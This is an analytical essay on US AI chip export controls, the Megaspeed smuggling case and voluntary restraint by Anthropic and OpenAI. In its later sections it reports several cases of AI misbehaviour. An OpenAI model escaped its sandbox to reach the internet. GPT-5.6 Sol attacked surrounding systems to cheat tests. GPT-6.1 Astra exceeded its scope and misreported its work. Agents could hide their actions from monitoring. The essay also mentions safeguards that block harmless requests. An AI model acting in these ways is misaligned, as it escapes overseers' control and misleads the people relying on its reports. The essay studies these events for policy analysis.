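The early controls mainly covered chips going to China and a limited group of other countries. In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended licensing to the whole world. The framework was meant to control how computing power spread, since chips sold to a friendly country could be resold to China or rented to Chinese companies.

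The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy American chips almost freely. China, the other countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau remained shut out. Each country in the large middle tier, which included India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, had a cap of about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s.

Buyers in the middle tier had some ways to get chips outside the cap. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, as a low-volume order without a licence, according to the legal summary *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Data-centre companies could also apply to become "validated end users". Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for universal status, which let them build in many countries but limited where they could put their computing power, according to Trade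 Compliance Resource Hub. Companies from elsewhere could apply only for national status, which capped what they could install.

The rule added the first entry for an AI model to the Commerce Control List, number 4E091, which covered unpublished model weights. It exempted open-weight models because anyone could already download them.

Chip sellers and cloud companies objected strongly to the rule. Nvidia said it would hold back innovation and weaken America's lead, and Microsoft warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. Governments in that tier resented being treated as less than allies. Anthropic wanted BIS to keep the rule and to lower the amount that buyers could get without a licence. Each company again took the position that suited its business, but Microsoft's argument has some force, because a country that can't get American chips at scale has a reason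 to help build up another supplier.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the announcement came amid protests from industry and American partners, and that the replacement had no clear outline. For the next eighteen months the rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, and companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied.

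### A share for the government

The Trump administration first tightened the controls, telling Nvidia in April 2025 that it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, publicly called the export controls a failure and took his case to the White House. In July, shortly after he met President Trump, Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant the licences.

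In August it became public that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for permission to make those sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, with the government taking 25%. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, the government's measure of chip performance. Its TPP is over six times that of the H20.

The government needed a legal way to collect the payment, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA forbids fees for licence applications. When Nvidia reported its results that August, the government had published no regulation establishing the 15% share. For the H200, the administration used an import tariff instead. The January 2026 licensing policy required tests in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to enter the country on their way to China, and a 25% tariff applied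 when they did. The same BIS policy capped the volume a seller could ship to China at half the volume it sold to American customers.

Nvidia meanwhile lobbied Congress against the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers first. Congress left the bill out of its defence legislation in December 2025, though Nvidia's lobbying was only one of several pressures on it. The January policy kept a weaker form of the idea in its certificate of sufficient American supply.

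For a time, Beijing then did more than Washington to keep Nvidia's chips out of China. In the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Chinese customs officers reportedly turned H200s away in January 2026, before Beijing approved some purchases. By November 2026 the United States had allowed only limited H200 shipments under licence, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

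The administration also considered a rule that would have tied large chip purchases to investment in American AI infrastructure by the buyer's country. A draft circulated in early 2026, and the Commerce Department withdrew it in March.

A government that takes a share of sales has a financial interest in allowing them. If H20 sales had reached the $8 billion a quarter that Nvidia said it was losing, a 15% share would have been worth $1.2 billion a quarter, and a 25% share $2 billion. Officials who refused licences would have cost the government that income. National security gives no reason to charge for a chip that is safe to sell, and the payment doesn't make an unsafe chip safer, because the buyer can do just as much with it after Nvidia has paid.

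The charge has some merit because it makes each sale a little less attractive to the seller and returns part of the profit to a public that bears part of the risk. The government's share of $50 million in sales would have been at most $7.5 million, which is tiny beside the federal budget, so it seems unlikely that anyone in the Treasury approved H20 sales for the money. The more plausible worry is precedent, because companies and foreign governments have now seen that a security control can be negotiated.

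The sales have a downside even if the government's motives are sound. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the H200 policy improves China's ability to develop frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have. Trump disagrees about chips below the very top of the range. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said in November 2026, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

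### Megaspeed and the checks on customers

Legal sales were only part of the trade. The best-known case of suspected diversion concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia*, a Reuters report in The Standard, cites business filings that show the company's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million.

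In September 2024 a BIS officer visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia, and American officials were troubled to learn that Nvidia equipment there was still in its original boxes, ready to be moved once the officer left. They suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive proof, according to Tayyar.org's *لغز Megaspeed*, an Arabic account of a New York Times investigation. The investigation became public in October 2025. Its central allegation, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, was that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia processors and either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China.

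Shipping the chips to China without a licence would be a crime, but the United States tolerated renting out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company at the time, as ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026) points out. Megaspeed managed data-centre access for large Chinese companies such as Alibaba, so a good part of its business may have been lawful even if the suspicions are right.

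Later reporting makes physical diversion look more likely without proving it. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* relays a Financial Times investigation, based partly on trade data, which found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported $4.6 billion of hardware between December 2024 and December 2025. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that many of the processors then travelled through several countries into China. When Indonesian police raided another subsidiary in 2026, they reportedly found server racks with the processors missing, though that doesn't show where the processors went.

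In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation. Their joint statement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred" and announced no charges against Megaspeed. Singapore's police are conducting their own investigation. Megaspeed denies any violation, and Nvidia's internal inquiry found no evidence of diversion.

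The statement also disclosed that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports a New York Times claim that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for eight months after that, directly from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission. It told the Financial Times that it blocked Megaspeed and a subsidiary in 2025 and refuses any sale by a server maker that names Megaspeed. If both accounts are accurate, the department was approving shipments to a group it was investigating. If not, the public evidence doesn't show which account is wrong.

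Nvidia's checks on new customers were fairly easy to pass. A server maker seeking Nvidia systems at scale had to show that its end customer had three years of corporate records and was not majority-owned by Chinese nationals. According to the Financial Times investigation, Chinese buyers who had lost their supplier worked around these conditions by acquiring an existing offshore company and presenting it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had existed under another name since 2015, so it had the records. A seller that earns money on each approved order has little reason to look further once the paperwork is complete.

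Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly resigned after the affair. Press reports had linked him to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him and whom some American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He reportedly told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The board reportedly opened an independent investigation on 8 November 2026. It accepted his resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day, according to a company filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). CBS News connected the resignation to the revelations, but neither the filing nor Nvidia's announcement gives a reason.

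The spying claim is an allegation, which China's government rejects. Singapore's government says it never investigated Alice Huang. Her position at Megaspeed is also unclear, since media reports say she left as managing director in late 2023, while the American statement describes investigators interviewing her as chief executive after June 2025. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that its information or national security had been compromised (Nairametrics, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as company appoints Colette Kress interim CEO*, 2026). Nobody has publicly shown that the relationship changed what Nvidia sold or to whom, and Nvidia's weak customer checks would be a problem even without it.

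Besides the Megaspeed case, the joint statement cites six investigations into chip smuggling worth billions of dollars, in which 17 people have been charged. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* describes the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers made by Super Micro, a California company. The government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

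Within days of Huang's resignation, BIS issued a rule aimed at rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it has been in force since 19 November 2026 even though BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

Its main provision requires a company to get a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to certain data centres anywhere outside the United States. These are data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS decides applications case by case.

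An H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of 750. Far fewer newer chips are needed to reach the threshold, and a little over four of the 72-chip GB200 racks that Megaspeed advertises would be enough. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule allowed a buyer more than twice as much without a licence.

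The threshold is low for a cloud business, but a developer could still carry out small and medium projects below it, though not the largest ones. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the full training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, which 760 of those chips could complete in about five months. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size the Diffusion Rule treated as the frontier, would take the same chips about ten years if they ran at 40% of full speed.

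An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work between buildings, because the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", separate sites whose networks let them work as a single resource. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a digital connection is enough for sites to count as linked. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Those chips couldn't exchange data quickly enough to train one large model well, but they could answer users or run many small experiments.

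The rule also applies to chips that are already installed, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. If a data centre in Malaysia buys its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale's lawyers point out that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

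Exporters must find out who is behind a data centre's customers. They have to obtain information on the data centre's own checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the exporter can't claim ignorance. Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, while National Law Review describes the lack of an answer as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. The duty also covers, for example, a Singaporean customer that trains a model for a Chinese company. These checks go well beyond the three years of records that satisfied Nvidia, but they still rely on the seller to carry them out.

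A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system.

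Two exemptions favour existing business. American-owned companies can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier reports to BIS every month, though the data-centre provision still applies to American operators. That provision exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. Chinese internet companies use a large part of their chip capacity for these systems. The exemption is hard to police because the same chips could train a language model at night, and enforcement relies on the operator noticing.

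BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in the same document, saying that it "has never been enforced". This removed the country tiers, the approval scheme for data centres, and most of the exceptions. It also removed 4E091, the only entry on the control list written for model weights. The government is now stricter about the chips that a Chinese company may rent, but has dropped a control on the model weights those chips could be used to produce. BIS can still send a letter requiring a licence for a particular model.

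BIS also claims that part of this was already law, because an older provision on chips exported "for" a restricted company had always covered a data centre if such a company was the buyer or remotely used more than half of its computing power. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advisory opinions on remote access, and a company that followed them could now have a violation to report. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments significant but contestable.

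BIS announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of a split within the government.

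Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. According to Hindustan Times, the New York Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales to China. The New York Times also reported that a company due to run a Malaysian data centre for a Chinese technology giant is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. No official finding supports these press allegations. The joint statement on Megaspeed praises Lutnick's work, but his own department helped write it. If an official's family did profit from such a client, the conflict of interest would be much more direct than the one created by paying a 25% share to the Treasury.

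### How much have the controls slowed China?

The best evidence that the controls work comes from people who want the chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In a December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge partly to using less computing power than the leading closed models. Companies have a motive to blame shortages for their shortcomings, but prices also suggest that chips are scarce. Smuggled processors sell in China for several times their retail price, according to the Financial Times's sources, and buyers wouldn't pay that if they could easily get enough chips elsewhere. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters found Chinese AI companies trying to lock in overseas capacity before the November rule arrived.

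Even with serious smuggling, chip controls can leave Chinese developers with far fewer chips than they would have bought in an open market. Expert estimates cited by the New York Times put the number of banned chips that reached China at perhaps hundreds of thousands. But smuggled chips cost more, come without normal support, and are harder to assemble into one very large cluster than chips ordered from the manufacturer.

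Nvidia's strongest argument against the controls is about their long-run effects. If Chinese companies can't buy American chips, their money goes to Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which can spend it on better products. Chinese programmers learn to write software for those products, and Nvidia loses revenue that would have paid for its own research. China would eventually have an independent industry that Washington can't influence. There were early signs of this in September 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, although the controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres. But in June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, which is few for a country of China's size, although the estimate is now old.

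Beijing's conduct weakens Nvidia's argument. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington was willing to allow them, so it evidently wants a domestic chip industry whether or not American chips are available. More sales might slow that industry by taking some of its customers, but Beijing can limit those sales.

Critics and supporters of the controls both cite DeepSeek. It trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s, at a reported computing cost of about $5.6 million, and V3 competed with much more expensive American models. Critics say Chinese engineers learned to use chips more efficiently because they had fewer of them. Supporters answer that Nvidia designed the H800 to fit under the 2022 limit, so V3 is evidence that the limit was too loose. The supporters' argument seems stronger. DeepSeek also published its methods, so a rival with ten times as many chips can use them too and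 still benefit from having more chips.

Still, the controls have not stopped China from building strong models. The CSIS report reproduced by The Republic of Agora found that China's AI industry remained competitive despite successive administrations' efforts to restrict it. The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers and slowed them down. Nobody can measure the delay well, partly because no version of the policy lasted long enough to judge. Washington permitted the H20, restricted it and permitted it again within about four months in 2025. For most of the time since 2022, Chinese companies could also legally rent abroad the same chips they could not buy.

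## Will companies hold back a dangerous model on their own?

Chip controls limit what foreign developers can build, but they don't stop an American company from selling, in the United States, a dangerous model it has already built. The company needs no federal licence to do so. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give up money or time several times between September 2025 and November 2026, citing safety or national security.

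The value of a company's decision to hold back a model depends on what the company gave up, whether rivals did the same, how easily it could reverse the decision, and who outside the company could check it. All of these decisions were easy to reverse in one sense, because a company can drop a limit it set for itself whenever it likes. But one has lasted more than a year, while others lasted only weeks.

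### A ban on Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it doesn't serve. It already refused customers located in China, but until then a Chinese group could buy through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and Amodei later estimated the loss at several hundred million. A loss of $300 million, for example, would be about 6.5% of the company's 2025 revenue. That is a lot to give up voluntarily, and probably the clearest sacrifice of revenue among these decisions. However, both estimates come from the company, and it isn't clear what period they cover.

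The ban also served Anthropic's commercial interests. The company said Chinese-owned firms could use its models to improve their own through distillation, so some of the customers it turned away were potential competitors.

OpenAI and Google already kept users in China off their services, but Anthropic's ownership test went further than their public rules at the time. The US government adopted a similar idea for rented chips in November 2026, when BIS based its remote-access rule on where a customer's ultimate parent is located.

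Outsiders can't see how thoroughly Anthropic applies its test. A buyer can hide its owner from an AI company, as some Chinese buyers reportedly did with Nvidia.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had no plans to put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times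 without catching the flaw.

Anthropic offered the model to organisations that could use it for defence. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got hosted access to find weaknesses in their own systems. So did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

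The idea was to give defenders a head start, which helps only if they can repair their software before attackers get a similar tool. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and fixing them had become the slow part. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. It also wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet.

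One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that it described as "made safe for general use". When a request touches on certain topics, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the safeguards are meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that at least 95% of sessions run without the older model, and that Anthropic admits it blocks some harmless requests. The price was $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. This was less than half the price of Mythos Preview but double that of Anthropic's Opus models.

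The two June announcements are hard to reconcile completely. On 2 June Anthropic had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, because the same question can come from an attacker or a defender. Fable 5 partly avoids the need for precision by sending all requests on some topics, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. So the safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June and Anthropic may have been cautious about announcing them, or the company may have accepted a lower standard than it had described the week before. Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

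The restriction cost Anthropic little, because it delayed general sales of one class of model by nine weeks while the company went on selling its other models. The $100 million in credits is a little more than Anthropic took in on an average day in the first half of 2026, and the credits cost less to supply than their list price. Many of the recipients were also large businesses of the kind Anthropic wants as long-term customers.

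Anthropic has voluntarily kept part of the restriction, separately from the Commerce Department order that interrupted access to both models in June. By November, the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting can use it with fewer safeguards for security or biology work, for $8 and $40 per million tokens. Anthropic normally stores Mythos customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse, but some verified security customers who already had an agreement against storage can keep that agreement.

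Anthropic's own test results show that dangerous abilities spread quickly through its product range. On one cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. A model outside the Mythos class therefore has cyber skills at least comparable to those Anthropic was restricting a short time earlier. Filters keep these skills from the public, so the restraint depends on how well the filters work.

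### Are the warnings marketing?

Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements of danger are scare tactics, and Project Glasswing fits that suspicion fairly well, because a company that wanted attention might have acted just as Anthropic did. Anthropic announced a model too powerful to sell, named a list of famous partners, and two months later sold the public a version of it at a premium price.

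There is good evidence, though, that the abilities were real. The makers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel fixed the flaws that Anthropic had described in their software. For many flaws that were still open, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash, which makes it hard for the company to invent its findings afterwards.

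The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, using a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full control. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison found the risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time.

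These checks rebut the charge that Anthropic made up the danger. They can't show why it restricted the model, since a true warning can also be good advertising. For public safety, the motive matters less than what a company does when a true warning would hurt its business, for instance because the danger would put customers off. Glasswing doesn't test this, because customers wanted the same skill that made the model dangerous.

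### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision with its coming model, Astra. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra was at the "Critical" cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous abilities. A model is at this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also at this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

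On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by human experts, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file.

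OpenAI then split the product in much the same way as Anthropic had. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend them to more defenders later. OpenAI sold the rest of the model widely. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added filters behind the model, and put stricter limits on accounts it considered risky. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on the filters and monitoring to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

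Splitting the product makes good business sense under the release formula, because withholding the few most dangerous functions may remove much of the expected harm while keeping nearly all of V, the profit from the release. The drawback for OpenAI was mostly disruption to users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its safeguards might wrongly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. When a business runs Astra through the API, a flagged task ends. Some customers may leave over that, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to loosen the safeguards later, and it has said it will keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

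Two leading developers have now restricted the cyber functions of their best models, which is some evidence that the practice can spread without a law. But OpenAI itself designed the framework, ran most of the published tests and decided, 25 days after its first public warning, that its safeguards were sufficient.

### The training pauses

A company can also slow down while it is still training a model, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. Slowing training costs more than limiting a few functions, because it delays every product that would have followed.

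The first pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because of that incident and the early results on Astra. It stopped certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it better isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring. Some larger reinforcement learning runs, in which a model improves by trial and reward, stayed on hold for longer. The biggest restarted on 28 August under new security requirements.

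OpenAI then tested whether Astra would repeat what went wrong in the July incident. It gave the model the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model that behaves well in one simulated setting may not in another.

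Another incident followed within weeks, in September, when an internal research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the halt, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's escape to 2 September, while other reports date it to 20 September, so the halt lasted less than a month and perhaps less than two weeks.

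OpenAI hasn't published what the pauses cost. Two weeks is short compared with the months that training takes, but expensive chips may have stood idle or done less valuable work. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. But each company was responding to incidents involving its own models, and neither had agreed to wait for the other. Both have since said it would make sense to pace development.

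The pauses got more outside scrutiny than the decisions to restrict models. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety groups, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. In October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Still, outsiders had found problems OpenAI would have had little reason to publicise. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

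### The release OpenAI cancelled

In late September OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its best model. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

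This is the best example of a company withholding a finished frontier product from everyone. OpenAI gave up the sales a better model would have brought while it was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers, though it kept selling the original GPT-6 Astra and released a cheaper model. OpenAI may have been protecting its product as much as the public, because the faults also made the model less useful to customers. An office worker can't rely on a model that goes beyond its instructions and misreports what it did, and a bank would probably refuse to use it.

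The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, nearly two months after the cancellation and days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI promoted the model's skill at building financial models, its documents that "read less like AI", and its low price relative to Anthropic's best Fable model. Two months may well be enough to correct the faults in GPT-6.1, and the timing doesn't show that OpenAI rushed. But OpenAI had itself decided that GPT-6.1 failed, and it wanted to release the replacement. Outsiders can't easily compare the two models because the public never got GPT-6.1.

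### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

A promise made in advance can do more than these decisions about particular customers, models or incidents, because the company sets the conditions before it knows how much money it will have to give up. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known promise of this kind. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

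Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. In an appendix, Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

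This leaves out what seems the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts that a leader takes the fewest precautions when its lead is small, which is also when Anthropic's promise to delay stops applying. Version 3.0 also defines "highly capable" narrowly. The model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model that was extremely good at hacking but not at AI research wouldn't qualify. Cyber-attacks aren't among the policy's four danger thresholds either, so when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview six weeks later, it seems to have gone beyond anything it had promised in the policy.

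Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. The first was that the danger levels proved hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The second reason was that the political climate in Washington had come to favour growth and competitiveness over safety rules. The third was that a company couldn't meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

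Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Gan's model only partly supports this, because rivals in the model slow down somewhat when one lab does, so stopping alone isn't useless. Every company in the race can also make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop.

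An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means the original pledge was weaker than many people had believed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credits it for admitting this rather than quietly changing the rules just before a release.

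Until then, the pledge had not been very hard to keep. Anthropic introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 and says it could do so at reasonable cost. It rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels, where compliance might have meant stopping, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the pledge at that point.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, revising its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Once two leading companies have such clauses, a careless third company can lead both to weaken their commitments.

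The new policy does let outsiders see more. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and an independent expert must review any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic's record of later changes (2026) says that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review and must approve the reviewer. That same month, the company made explicit that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, still contains the appendix on competitors.

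Outside reviewers can criticise a decision in public, but they can't block it. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the protections are adequate and whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Trust only if a major part of their case is that rivals' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

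## What happened when the United States put a running model under export control?

Anthropic's policy lets two of its officers decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In June 2026, the US government overrode one of those decisions three days after the release by putting two Anthropic models under export control while customers were using them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

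### Eighteen days in June

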